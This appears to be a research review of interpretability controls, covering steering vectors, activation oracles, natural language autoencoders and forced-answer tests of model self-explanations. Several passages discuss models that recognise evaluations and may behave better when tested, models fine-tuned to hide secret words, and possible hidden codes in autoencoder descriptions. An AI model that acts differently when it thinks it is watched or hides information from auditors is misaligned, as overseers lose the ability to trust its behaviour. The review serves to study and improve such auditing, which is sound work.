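They also kept the direction fixed and changed the case. For each of 64 facts, they wrote one prompt in which the user is wrong and another in which the user is right. A vector for correcting mistakes should help with the first prompt without harming the second. They tested two models with two scoring methods, and scores improved in all four combinations when the user was wrong. But in three of them, the score for the correct answer fell too far when the user was right. These vectors seem to have made the models oppose the user whether or not the user was wrong, which a test with only mistaken users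 would not have shown.

Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, reports more favourable results. He tested CAA on seven behaviours, including sycophancy and refusal, in four models, and kept 109 combinations of vector and strength. On new questions, steering raised the probability of the intended answer by an average of 0.124. For each combination he drew 20 directions of each of three kinds and counted how often steering beat their 97.5th percentile:

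| Comparison | Combinations in which steering won |
|---|---|
| Random, same length | 105 of 109 |
| Random, same KL divergence | 92 of 109 |
| Shuffled labels, same length | 79 of 109 |

Vectors made from shuffled labels were again the hardest to beat, especially in Llama 3.1, where the steering vector won only 17 of 32 comparisons. Their average effect was close to zero, but that would be expected even if many of them resembled the original vector, because about as many point away from it as toward it. The number of wins is therefore more informative than the difference in averages. Raj treats these counts as descriptive rather than as significance tests because each comparison used only 20 draws.

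### Random directions and rival concepts

Steering with a random direction can also change a model's output. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), one random direction lowered a measure of social content in stories by 6.6 percentage points at one strength and 7.8 at another, though the vectors under test had much larger effects. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) reports that some of the larger Qwen models drift toward English under random steering. An experimenter therefore has to measure the effect of random directions rather than assume it is zero.

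A random direction also lacks what a concept shares with related concepts. *Rule vs. Consequence* (2026) found that a vector for rule-based moral reasoning shifted a model's answers by 1.715, compared with 0.778 and 0.640 for two random vectors, and took this to confirm that the vector captures meaningful structure. With only two random vectors, the lowest possible p-value is 1/3. Even a thousand random vectors would not have shown whether the vector represents rule-based reasoning or moral reasoning in general.

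Xu and Sun (2026), in *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*, therefore compared each vector with one for a rival concept. They built vectors for Kantian ethics, which judges an act by the rule it follows, and for utilitarianism, which judges it by the welfare it produces. Each vector came from the difference between a prompt that requested the framework and a neutral prompt. A language model then scored every response for both frameworks, on a scale from 0 to 1. They define

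specificity = target's score with its own vector − target's score with the rival's vector

In three models, instructions in the prompt separated the two frameworks by 0.75 to 1 point, but the vectors did not separate them. In the main experiment, specificity was always below 1/12 of a point, the researchers' threshold for a useful difference. At the higher strength, between a twentieth and a third of the paired responses were identical word for word, which is evidence that doesn't depend on the scoring model.

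The two vectors can be written as s + d and s − d, where s is the part they share and d is the part that distinguishes them. The distinguishing part made up only 5–8% of a vector's squared length. The shared part resembled the effect of asking for some ethical framework without naming one. Vectors for an optimistic and a pessimistic tone had less in common, and at a higher strength they passed the same test in all three models, so the ethical vectors did not fail because the test is impossible to pass.

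*Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) similarly found that a sycophancy vector was almost equally aligned with the activations for sycophantic agreement and for agreement with true statements. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) requires three results before it attributes an effect to a concept. The concept's vector must make the concept's word more likely relative to a rival concept's word, the rival's vector must do the reverse, and random directions must do neither.

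### The same vector with different answer letters

Many steering experiments use multiple-choice questions, where a vector could favour a letter instead of a meaning. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, tested this on situations in which a behaviour is taboo, normal or expected. They built CAA vectors from questions in which A meant *taboo*, B *normal* and C *expected*. They then kept the vectors fixed and reassigned the letters. These are average shifts over four models, minus the effect of random vectors of the same length:

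| Meaning of A / B / C | Shift toward the intended meaning | Shift toward the original letter |
|---|---|---|
| taboo / normal / expected (original) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| taboo / expected / normal | 2.18 | 4.13 |
| normal / taboo / expected | 0.56 | 3.56 |
| expected / normal / taboo (reversed) | 0.02 | 3.19 |
| expected / taboo / normal | −0.33 | 3.00 |
| normal / expected / taboo | −0.97 | 3.07 |

With the original letters, the vectors seem to work and easily outperform the random ones. When the order is reversed, the average shift toward the intended meaning vanishes, but most of the shift toward the letter remains. For example, a vector built to favour *expected* over *taboo* favoured C over A in the original order. If it still favours C after the reversal, it favours *taboo*, because C now stands for *taboo*.

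The letters evidently entered the vectors through the activations the researchers used to build them. When the researchers instead took activations from the end of the description, before the answer options appeared, the effect on the letters fell by 98%. They also computed the directions that most affect the letters' logits. The part of the CAA vectors in the subspace these directions span had only 15.4% of the vectors' squared length but produced 96.3% of the effect on the letters.

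For comparison, Gao and colleagues built a vector from the average gradient of the difference between two letters' logits. Its letter effect, measured in probability, was 0.417, nearly twice the CAA vector's 0.215. A vector optimized for an output letter thus showed the same pattern more strongly than the CAA vector, which was supposed to represent a social norm.

The problem occurs only with some datasets and models. On a dataset of everyday moral judgements, the vectors followed the meaning under all five new assignments of letters. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, they followed the letters in three models but the meaning in Qwen. Results can also differ between multiple-choice questions and free text. Published refusal vectors strongly affected multiple-choice answers in two Llama 2 models but did not increase refusal in open-ended responses.

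A vector's effect can also depend on which answer is already more probable. *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes a vector built to favour correct answers in Gemma 3. It favoured whichever answer was initially more probable, whether correct or wrong.

### A task vector in Llama and in Qwen

Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, studied vectors that make a model perform a task, such as translating English words into Spanish. They gave the model ten examples, such as *dog → perro*, and a new word. They then paired the Spanish words with the wrong English ones, so that the examples no longer demonstrated the task, and tried to restore the translation by adding a function vector. A function vector is an average of outputs from selected parts of the model on correct prompts, not a mean difference between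 pairs.

To define a full effect of 1, they ran the shuffled prompt but replaced the last token's activations with those from the correct prompt, at the chosen layer and every later one. They tested translation in Llama and converting verbs to the past tense in Qwen, with 64 new prompts each. All comparison directions had the same length as the function vector:

| | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Function vector for the task | 0.824 | 0.544 |
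| Structured comparison directions | at most 0.085 | 0.612 to 0.665 |
| Random direction | at most 0.085 | 0.175 |

In Llama, only the task's own vector worked. In Qwen, three other structured directions worked at least as well, although a random one did not. Comparing the Qwen vector only with random directions would have made it look specific to the task.

However, the three structured directions are not equally good controls. One was the difference between the correct and shuffled activations for the same prompt, and another was an average of such differences. Both are related to the task, so their success in Qwen isn't strong evidence against the claim that the original vector is specific to verb tense. The third was a function vector for a different task, so its success is much stronger evidence against that claim.

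Shih and colleagues also tested whether the vector recreates a state that the model reaches on its own. The function vectors were 26 times as long as the typical difference between correct and shuffled activations in Llama, and 77 times as long in Qwen. Scaled down to that typical length, they had almost no effect (0.017 and 0.007). Inserting the activation from the correct prompt at the chosen layer alone also did almost nothing (−0.015 and 0.014). The vector's success therefore can't be explained by its restoring the natural activation in that one place. The model may still represent the task internally, with the relevant information at other positions or spread over several layers.

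The researchers obtained much better evidence of natural use in a model they had trained to track a changing state. The model wrote down the state after each move. At one step, they changed a hidden part of the activation for the written state but left the text unchanged. The model then applied the next move to the altered state in 80% of cases in one version of the task and 91% in another, compared with about 2% when they edited control subspaces of the same size. When they kept the edit and changed the next move, the result changed accordingly, which would not happen with a vector that merely favoured one answer.

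A function vector also produced the desired next state in 64.3% of new cases in the first version of the task, so it would look similar to the edit to the hidden state if judged only by output. But its typical cosine with that edit was only 0.25, and at most 13.4% of its squared length lay in the subspace that stores the state.

### Steering for traits and test awareness

AI laboratories use steering to study traits and test safety. Anthropic's *persona vectors* reports that steering a model against traits such as sycophancy, after training had instilled them, reversed the unwanted changes but also made the model less intelligent. Steering with a random vector that disturbs the model equally could show how much of that loss comes from the disturbance itself, whatever its direction.

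Such comparisons matter even more in safety tests. A model that recognizes a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use, so researchers try to suppress that recognition with a steering vector. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, steering against vectors for test awareness and related concepts made the model cooperate more with misuse but had limited effects on deception and power-seeking. If vectors for unrelated concepts weaken the model's refusals just as much, the increase in cooperation is not evidence of how the model behaves when it thinks nobody is testing it.

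That condition may not hold. The news site gentic.news reports that the UK AI Security Institute replicated this kind of experiment with GLM-5, an open-weight model. The site questions whether unrelated vectors, such as one about shelf placement, are a neutral control. If such vectors also change the model's behaviour, the experimenter can still use them to estimate the general effect of steering, but should credit the test-awareness vector only with any effect beyond that. Xu and Sun add that a test-awareness vector might work through something it shares with related concepts, which unrelated vectors would not reveal.

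Another option is to keep the vector and change the question. In experiments with Claude Opus 4.1, *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) added a vector for a concept and tested whether the model noticed an injected thought. A vector could lead the model to say it noticed one just by making "yes" more likely. So the researchers added the same vectors while asking unrelated questions to which the model normally answers no, and found no increase in "yes" answers.

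*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) repeated this control on other models and also found no general bias toward "yes". But steering made the models answer "yes" far more often to questions that were still clearly absurd but more similar to the one about injected thoughts.

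## Language models that describe any activation

An activation verbalizer is a second language model that takes a vector from the first model and describes it in words. Verbalizers are convenient because anyone can read their output and they produce fluent text about any vector. But the text may not come from the activation, because the verbalizer can also draw on the wording of the question, the text that the first model was reading, or its own knowledge of the world.

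### Two ways to train a verbalizer

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to answer questions about activations. The subject model, which is the one under study, reads a prompt, and the researcher records some of its activations at one layer. The oracle is a copy of the same model with a small set of additional trained weights. Its own prompt contains a placeholder for each recorded activation and a question, such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" At each placeholder, the researcher adds the recorded activation v to the oracle's activation h:

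new activation = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

This is the same operation as steering, but the aim is to get a description of v rather than to change the model's behaviour. The formula keeps the direction of v and rescales it to the length of h.

Karvonen and colleagues trained the oracles on about a million examples with known answers. Some examples were questions about the instructions the subject model had received, and others were yes-or-no questions about a text. In more than half, the oracle had to predict up to 20 tokens just before or after the recorded activations. They then tested the oracles on models that had not been used in training, including copies of Gemma-2-9B that other researchers had fine-tuned to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that uses the model's internals.

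Nobody has known answers to a question such as "What is the model thinking?" Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid the need for them by training two copies of the subject model together. The first, the verbalizer, receives one activation h and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The second, the reconstructor, sees only those paragraphs and outputs a vector ĥ, which should be as close as possible to h. The usual score is the share of variance explained:

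1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − mean activation‖²)

A reconstructor that always returned the mean activation would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. Autoencoders for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8. (*Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles* (2026) describes a similar design, which its author developed independently.)

The verbalizer is trained by reinforcement learning. It writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes the ones that led to better reconstructions more probable. Unmodified copies of the subject model wrote nonsense, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained both copies on examples before reinforcement learning. They asked Claude Opus 4.5 to read snippets of text and guess what a language model would be thinking about at the end of each one. The verbalizer learned to write such guesses, and the reconstructor learned to turn them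 into activations. During reinforcement learning, a penalty for drifting too far from this starting style helps keep the text readable.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders*, a summary for general readers, says the researchers consider an explanation good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction of the activation. Neither this standard nor the training objective requires the explanation to be true.

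### Answers that don't need the activation

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested two older verbalizers. Patchscopes inserts an activation into an untrained copy of the model. Latent interpretation tuning (LIT) trains the copy on questions and answers, as Activation Oracles later did on a larger scale. The test questions, from an existing benchmark, asked for facts such as a country's currency. As a baseline, Li and colleagues gave an ordinary copy of the model the original text and the question, but no activation. With Llama 3.1 8B, LIT and the baseline both got 64% right, and Patchscopes got 38%. With Ministral 8B, the baseline got 68%, LIT 61% and Patchscopes 27%.

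The verbalizers never saw the text, so they must have got the name of the country from the activation. But they could then have supplied the currency from their own knowledge. To see whether this would be enough to answer the questions, Li and colleagues trained a separate model to reconstruct the text from the activations, and had an ordinary language model answer from the reconstructed text. On four of the six kinds of question, this method did at least as well as LIT.

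A better test needs facts that only the subject model knows. Li and colleagues made up people, fine-tuned the subject model on their biographies and asked the verbalizers about them. In one version, the facts fitted what a person's name would suggest. In another, the researchers shuffled the facts among the people, and in a third, both the names and the facts were fantasy. These are the shares of correct answers about a person's country:

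| | Facts that fit the name | Shuffled facts | Fantasy names and facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only, no activation | 36% | 2% | 0% |
| Patchscopes | 17% | 9% | 0% |
| LIT | 72% | 3% | 0% |

LIT's apparent success at reading the subject model in the first column depended on facts that anyone could guess from the name. The subject model had also learned the fantasy facts, but neither verbalizer could report any of them. With the shuffled facts, the verbalizers' answers agreed better with the original facts than with the ones the subject model had learned.

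Li and colleagues also ran the reverse case, using a null model as the subject: the verbalizer had learned the fantasy facts and the subject model had not. A verbalizer that reported only the subject model's knowledge should have scored zero. LIT got 12–45% right, depending on the question, and Patchscopes got 24–50%. Lucky guesses explain some of this, because each question had at most ten possible answers, but the subject model didn't know even the list of possible answers.

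Li and colleagues' paper appeared before Activation Oracles, and Karvonen and colleagues replied to it by repeating the test with shuffled facts. On the open models, accuracy rose from about 5% for an untrained copy to about 14% for the full oracle. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, accuracy was 35%, but the amount of training made no clear difference. The oracles had never seen the biographies, so they probably read at least some of the facts from the activations. The subject models may have contributed to the low scores by not storing the facts very robustly. They answered over 80% of open questions about these people correctly but did little better than chance on yes-or-no questions about the same facts.

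*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* (2026) calls the general problem text inversion. Most of an oracle's training consists of predicting the words near an activation, so it can answer many questions by recovering and paraphrasing those words, without reading anything deeper. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw an extreme case in their own oracles. After two or three million examples of reproducing the preceding text, some oracles ignored the question and tried to reproduce the text instead.

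Oracles can also give answers that would suit almost any activation. In the post *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, 49.4% of the responses across 77 questions were generic. When asked whether the model was uncertain and what about, the oracle often replied that the model was uncertain about its calculations, which would fit most mathematics problems. More specific answers could be wrong. While the subject model worked on a problem about arranging plates in a circle, the oracle described arranging the letters of BANANA, a common textbook exercise. It seems to have identified the type of problem and invented the details.

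*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) reports that training the oracle on questions it can solve, but not by text inversion, led to modest but significant improvements on both problems.

### One text, three secrets

The most direct control for text inversion keeps the text the same and changes the model. *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) did this with the verbalizers of four published autoencoders, not with Activation Oracles. For each of the four subject models, the study used three fine-tuned copies that hid the words *moon*, *ship* and *snow*. All three copies received the same prompts, which contained none of these words, and the verbalizer was left unchanged.

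The description included the copy's own secret word at 12–25% of the positions in these prompts, and another copy's word at no more than 2.8%. It was therefore at least four times as likely to mention *moon* when *moon* was the copy's secret word as when the secret was one of the other words. Neither text inversion nor the verbalizer's own knowledge can explain this difference, because the text and the verbalizer were the same for every copy.

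This is good evidence that verbalizers can report something that is only in the subject model. But it may be a fairly easy case, because fine-tuning a model to think about one word can leave a strong trace of that word in its activations, even on unrelated prompts. A belief or plan that the model forms during a single conversation may be much harder to detect.

In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) combined activations for single words by arithmetic, as in *king* − *man* + *woman*, where the result should be close to *queen*. When the activations came from the words themselves, 80–87% of the descriptions of the combined vector named the expected word across the four models. The descriptions almost never named the subtracted word. The verbalizer might have described *woman* first and then named *queen* by association,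 so the researchers looked at cases in which the activation for the third word (*woman* in this example) never produced the expected word on its own. In those cases, the combined vector still produced it 77–82% of the time.

The descriptions evidently depend on the vector. But the vector is close to the activation for *queen*, which the verbalizer would receive if the subject model had read that word, so this experiment doesn't show that the verbalizer can report more than the text.

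### Withholding uncertain answers

Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that their oracles often answer even when their confidence is low. With a reliable measure of confidence, a user could discard the doubtful answers, which would amount to the oracle refusing to answer. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) compared five such measures on the secret-word task in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*. Combining 20 secret words, 100 prompts for the subject model and three questions for the oracle gave 6,000 answers for each of four oracles. Between 17% and 65% of the answers were correct.

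The oracle's ratings of its own confidence, from 0 to 100, gave no useful signal on any of the four. On one of them, it rated its wrong answers higher on average than its right ones. In an example from the researchers, the oracle gave one right and one wrong answer about a model that was hiding the word *blue*, and rated both at 100%.

Agreement among repeated answers worked much better. The researchers asked the same question 20 times with some randomness and measured how often the most common answer came up. For the two answers about *blue*, agreement was 75% for the right one and 10% for the wrong one. This was the best calibrated of the measures for free-text answers, meaning that answers with 75% agreement were right about 75% of the time. With enough labelled examples, the oracle's probability for its answer, once rescaled, was about as good and needed one answer instead of 20.

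When the auditor can list the possible words, a forced choice works even better. The researchers computed the probability the oracle gave to each of the 20 words and took the most probable one as its answer. This separated right from wrong answers best and also raised accuracy, more than doubling it in one case. The researchers explain that in free text, generic words such as "secret" compete with the real one.

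So agreement can be used to decide when to refuse to answer, and Bauer and colleagues, whom the study cites, already reduce hallucinations by keeping only answers above a threshold of agreement. But all 6,000 answers were about models that had a secret, so the results show that agreement separates right answers from wrong ones, not that it is low when there is nothing to find. Asked about an ordinary model, an oracle might return the same default word 20 times. A forced choice is even less suited to such a case, because the probabilities of the listed words always add up to 1, and one word can look convincing even if the model has no secret or has one that isn't on the list.

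### Oracles that learn to overlook a word

Filtering the answers doesn't help if the oracle has learned not to give the right one. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, tested whether an oracle gets better at finding a secret if it trains on activations from the very model that hides it. They fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to hide one of five words and trained a separate oracle on each copy. These are the results for copies that trained only on the secret-word task and were willing to give hints:

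| Oracle trained on | Named the exact word | Named the word or something close |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 94% | 99% |
| A copy hiding a different word | 71% | 86% |
| A copy hiding the same word | 35% | 51% |

The oracle with the most relevant training did worst. The difference between the last two rows shows that the damage was partly specific to the word. All the oracles did worse on copies that refused to give hints, and the oracles differed less from one another.

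Probes could still read the word from the oracle's own activations, so the information had reached the oracle but was lost before it answered, mainly in the middle and later layers. A plausible reason is that every activation in the oracle's training carried a trace of the word, but the correct answers to its training questions didn't depend on the word. The oracle could have learned to ignore the trace.

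An auditor might well train a new oracle on a model they suspect, since its activations differ from those of the original. In these experiments, the new oracle would have worked less well than the one trained on the original model. The result comes from one fairly small model and five words, but it shows that an oracle's description can omit something that is plainly there.

### Autoencoders that start from false descriptions

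Autoencoder descriptions often contain false claims. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted single claims from descriptions and found that removing a true claim worsened the reconstruction more than removing a false one. The rate of false claims stayed roughly the same throughout training, even though this difference might have led training to favour true ones.

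A verbalizer first learns from descriptions that another language model guessed. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) cites a July 2026 experiment that tested how much these guesses matter. The experimenters trained autoencoders for Qwen2.5-7B with the published code, using 20,000 documents instead of 100,000. They changed only what Claude wrote for the warm start.

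In the mildest version, they added the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every description. After the warm start, the verbalizer reliably wrote it too. Reinforcement learning removed it completely within 100 steps, about an eighth of the training. Descriptions can't be longer than 150 tokens, and a sentence that is the same for every activation uses up some of them without giving the reconstructor any information.

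They then asked Claude to work a love of Carthage into the descriptions, for example through comparisons with the city's merchant networks. This was harder to separate from the useful content, but only 9% of descriptions still mentioned Carthage after 100 steps, and only 0.6% after 200. At the end, two in 1,000 mentioned it, neither with any sign of affection, and one of those was about Carthage College.

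For the third version, Claude had to work out what the model would be thinking about and then write something related but false. For a text about Latin American textile art, it wrote that the craft originated in 14th-century Portuguese fishing villages. The experimenters compared the resulting autoencoder with a normal one. To measure accuracy, they had Claude Opus 4.8 split the descriptions of 1,000 new texts into separate claims and judge each against the text. They call a claim plausible if it is true of the text, because nobody can check directly whether it is true of the model's computation.

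| | Normal warm start | False warm start |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| Variance explained at the end | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims at the end | 7.6% | 0.7% |

After training, 99.3% of the second autoencoder's claims were implausible, yet it rebuilt activations almost as well as the normal one. The false warm start is in effect a negative control for the reconstruction score. A score of 0.70 is little reason to believe a description if false descriptions can reach 0.68. The normal autoencoder's descriptions also became less accurate during training, even though its reconstructions improved.

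The experimenters suggest two explanations. The first is that a few true details account for most of the reconstruction. Even when Claude had to write falsehoods, it nearly always quoted the end of the text correctly, and the activation comes from that last position. Earlier work had found that deleting the paragraph about the last token ruined the reconstruction, while deleting the other two paragraphs hardly affected it. The experimenters also trained an autoencoder on that last paragraph alone, and it reached 0.67 in less training time.

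The other explanation is that the claims are consistently false. If a verbalizer always described texts about dogs as texts about cats, the reconstructor could learn that *cats* means *dogs*, and the description would work as a code. The researchers compare this to subliminal learning, in which a model picks up another model's favourite animal by training on lists of numbers that the other model wrote.

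Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes in their own autoencoders by paraphrasing the descriptions, changing their order and translating them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so the information isn't in the exact wording. But this test would miss a code of the second kind, because translating *cats* into French preserves its meaning. Both explanations could be true, but the evidence for the first is stronger, since the last paragraph alone accounts for almost the full score.

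Qwen2.5-7B is a small and rather old model, and the training set was also small. Anthropic's autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6 was much more accurate. About 64% of its claims about a text's theme were plausible, as were 28% of its claims about people or other entities and 24% of its claims about details. A false warm start might do less harm in a model like Opus, or be easier to correct. But the Opus autoencoder explained only 0.61 of the variance, less than either of the small autoencoders, so comparing the models also gives no reason to treat good reconstruction as a sign that an explanation is true.

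### False claims that still inform

Lek and colleagues measured accuracy and usefulness separately in four published autoencoders. One language model judged whether the source text supported each claim in a description. Another was given only the description and answered questions about the source text, such as its topic, sentiment or verb tense.

| Autoencoder for | Claims unsupported or contradicted | Source classified correctly |
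|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 79.4% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1% | 84.7% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 76.3% | 85.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 76.4% | 82.7% |

The reader could also pick the text's true continuation from ten candidates 97–99% of the time, although this is much easier when the description quotes the text's last few words.

One of their examples shows how both columns can be high. The source text gives the real name of Jonn Hart, a stage name, as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description is correct that the text gives somebody's real name, but it offers Kristopher Ellis and two other names. A reader could use the description to classify the text correctly but would get every name wrong.

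A good classification score might come from very general information, such as the topic. To test for more, Lek and colleagues used mismatched descriptions. They paired each text with a very similar one and wrote a question that the two texts answer differently. "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book" have nearly the same words, but they give opposite answers to the question of who lent the book. The reader answers the question about the first text twice, once with that text's description and once with the other's. The measure is

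separation = log(probability of the right answer with the matched description / its probability with the mismatched one)

If the descriptions say only that somebody lent a book, the reader gives the right answer a 50% probability with either one, and the separation is log 1 = 0. If each description leads the reader to give 90% to its own text's answer, the mismatched one leaves 10% for the right answer, and the separation is log 9, or about 2.2. This measures specificity directly, because only the target changes and the researchers made the two cases as similar as they could.

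Lek and colleagues trained three autoencoders of their own and tracked the measure during training. It rose from 0.6–1.1 after the warm start to 1.2–2.4 within a few hundred steps, so the descriptions became clearly more specific to their texts. By then, the right answer was on average roughly 3 to 11 times as probable with the matched description as with the mismatched one.

They also divided the separation into the gain from the matched description and the loss from the mismatched one, each compared with no description. The loss was much larger, at 0.91–1.86 compared with 0.31–0.49 for the gain. The arithmetic alone produces such a difference, so it doesn't show that the descriptions mislead more than they inform. Without a description the reader is at 50%, so the gain can't exceed log 2, or 0.69, while the loss has no limit. In the example with 90% and 10%, the gain is 0.59 and the loss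 1.61, even though both descriptions are equally good.

As the descriptions became more specific, they became less accurate. For the three autoencoders, the reconstruction score correlated at 0.78 to 0.96 with an index of unsupported claims and bad writing. Both rise during training, so the correlation doesn't prove that one causes the other. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found a flat rate of false claims in the Claude autoencoders, and it remains open whether better reconstruction has to make descriptions less accurate. Lek and colleagues left out claims about the model's hidden computation, which an auditor would most like to trust, because they can't be checked against the text.

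### Why reconstruction does not reward truth

A reconstructor uses any detail in an explanation that helps it reproduce the activation. If "Kristopher Ellis" produces a closer reconstruction than "a man's real name" does, perhaps because it shows that the text has just given a full name, the invented name earns a higher reward.

Lek and colleagues also found that some true information earns no reward at all. Suppose an activation H is equally likely to be any of four vectors of length 1: right (1, 0), left (−1, 0), up (0, 1) or down (0, −1). The description "horizontal" is true and rules out half of them. For any guess u of length 1, the average squared error is

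average of ‖H − u‖² = 2 − 2(u · μ)

where μ is the mean of the vectors that are still possible. The mean of all four is zero, and so is the mean of left and right. The best possible error is therefore 2 with or without the description, and a verbalizer that wrote "horizontal" would gain nothing from it.

The proposed remedy, Flow-NLA, also gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation to denoise. Suppose the true activation is "right" and the noisy copy lies at about (0.55, 0.5). From the copy alone, "right" and "up" are almost equally likely. The description "horizontal" rules out "up", so the reconstruction improves and the verbalizer gets a reward. Flow-NLA adds up this reward over many noise levels. In the example, the total is about log 2, as it should be for a description that halves the possibilities.

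On the same three models, the new training reduced the number of false claims without making the descriptions less useful for classification:

| | Unsupported or contradicted, ordinary training | With Flow-NLA | Classified correctly, ordinary training | With Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7% | 71.9% | 79.7% | 80.3% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 77.8% | 60.8% | 84.2% | 83.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 81.3% | 72.8% | 77.5% | 78.4% |

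The new descriptions were also better written, but most of their claims were still unsupported. Flow-NLA rewards descriptions for conveying a richer kind of information about the activation, and an invented name can still convey it. Lek and colleagues considered also training on the source text, which could penalize such inventions directly. They point out that this would push the verbalizer to state things it can't get from the activation.

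### Identifying a state without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that even if every claim in a description were true of the text, a successful reconstruction would not make it an explanation. The reconstructor needs only enough information to pick out the right activation, and a sentence can provide that without describing what the activation does in the model. Similarly, a library's shelf mark leads to exactly one book but needn't reveal anything about the plot.

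They contrast this with intervention tests, such as replacing a model's features for one US state with those for another and checking whether the model then names the second state's capital. The model's behaviour can refute the explanation in such a test, whereas in an autoencoder, a second network trained together with the first evaluates the description.

The argument is convincing about the reconstruction score, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't rely on that score alone. They used the autoencoder to look for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested but didn't say so. They generated descriptions at 50 random positions in each conversation and flagged the conversation if any description referred to a test. In a negative control of 50 ordinary coding sessions, the method flagged 2, both of which turned out to be about designing evaluations. It flagged more than 5% of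 conversations in 10 of 16 real evaluations, and in 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned a test in its own words. The rate fell or stayed the same when the researchers rewrote the prompts to look more realistic, and it rose or fell as expected when they steered the model toward or away from test awareness.

Šekrst and Geld accept that these results show some internal state that differs between tests and ordinary use, but they object to calling it a belief. A state that registered only the format of a benchmark, or how artificial a prompt looks, would respond to all three changes in the same way. One of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' controls partly answers this. It included real conversations that Anthropic's systems had flagged as harmful or as attempts to get around the model's safeguards. The rate was low there too, even though these conversations resemble safety tests in content.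 But they don't look like benchmarks, so the objection about format stands.

The steering experiments have a similar weakness. Claude Opus 4.6 was told to give an odd number, but its instructions revealed a reward for even ones, and it usually gave an even number. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the autoencoder's description, turned both versions back into activations and steered the model with the difference. The model then gave odd numbers more often than when it was steered with a random vector. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the description captured a belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld reply that the vector may simply carry the content of the edit, so that the model responds as if it had read a prompt saying that even numbers are penalized. A random vector is also a weak comparison, as the work on steering has shown, and a vector from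 an unrelated edit to the same description would be a better one.

The strongest case so far comes from an early version of Opus 4.6 that sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions kept mentioning Russian long before the answer began, though nobody had asked about it. Across five such conversations, each with a different language, mentions of the other foreign languages stayed close to zero, which is a good unrelated-target baseline. The researchers suspected faulty training data and later found prompts that someone had translated into English without translating the answers.

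An oracle would have been less convincing here because, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out, asking it whether the model thought the user was Russian would have suggested the answer. In their tests, rewording a question could change an oracle's scores by 10 points. The autoencoder was given no such hint, and the training data provided a check that didn't depend on either of its two networks.

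## Reasons given for answers the model was made to give

People can also ask a language model to explain its own answers, without a second model to read its activations. Chat models readily give a reason, and researchers use a forced-answer test to find out whether that reason depends on how the model reached its answer. They fix an answer the model would not have chosen, then ask the model why it chose that answer.

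Researchers can tell the model that it picked B when it picked A, write B into the conversation as if the model had said it, or add something to the prompt or the model's reasoning that pushes it toward B. The model may reject the answer, identify its actual cause, or invent a reason. Invented reasons serve as a negative control. If they look like the reasons the model gives for answers it did choose, a convincing reason is no evidence of how the model decided.

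### Swapped choices in people

The design comes from a 2005 psychology experiment in which Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people to choose between photographs of faces, secretly swapped the chosen face for the rejected one, and asked why they had chosen it. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) reports that participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time and gave detailed, confident reasons for choices they had never made. Psychologists call this choice blindness. When researchers later reversed people's answers to moral and political questions, participants noticed between a third and a half of the reversals.

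Wu repeated the experiment with 50 people who had to pick the better of two chatbot answers, a task that AI companies use to collect training data. Each participant judged 20 pairs. For four pairs, the page that asked for a justification showed the rejected answer under a heading that identified it as the participant's choice. Participants noticed 9% of the 200 swaps. Their reasons for the other swapped answers did not differ in length or timing from their reasons for real choices. One participant had picked an answer that traced Lucifer's title "morning star" to the planet Venus. The page then showed the other answer, which wrongly calls Lucifer a planet, and the participant praised its "specific and accurate information".

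Some of the reasons were invented, but others fitted the answer the participant had originally picked, so a trace of the real choice remained even though the participant reported nothing wrong. Others were too vague to match to either answer. Wu counted a swap as noticed only if the participant said so in the justification, so the count leaves out anyone who suspected a website fault but didn't mention it. About 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps.

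### Telling a model that it chose the other answer

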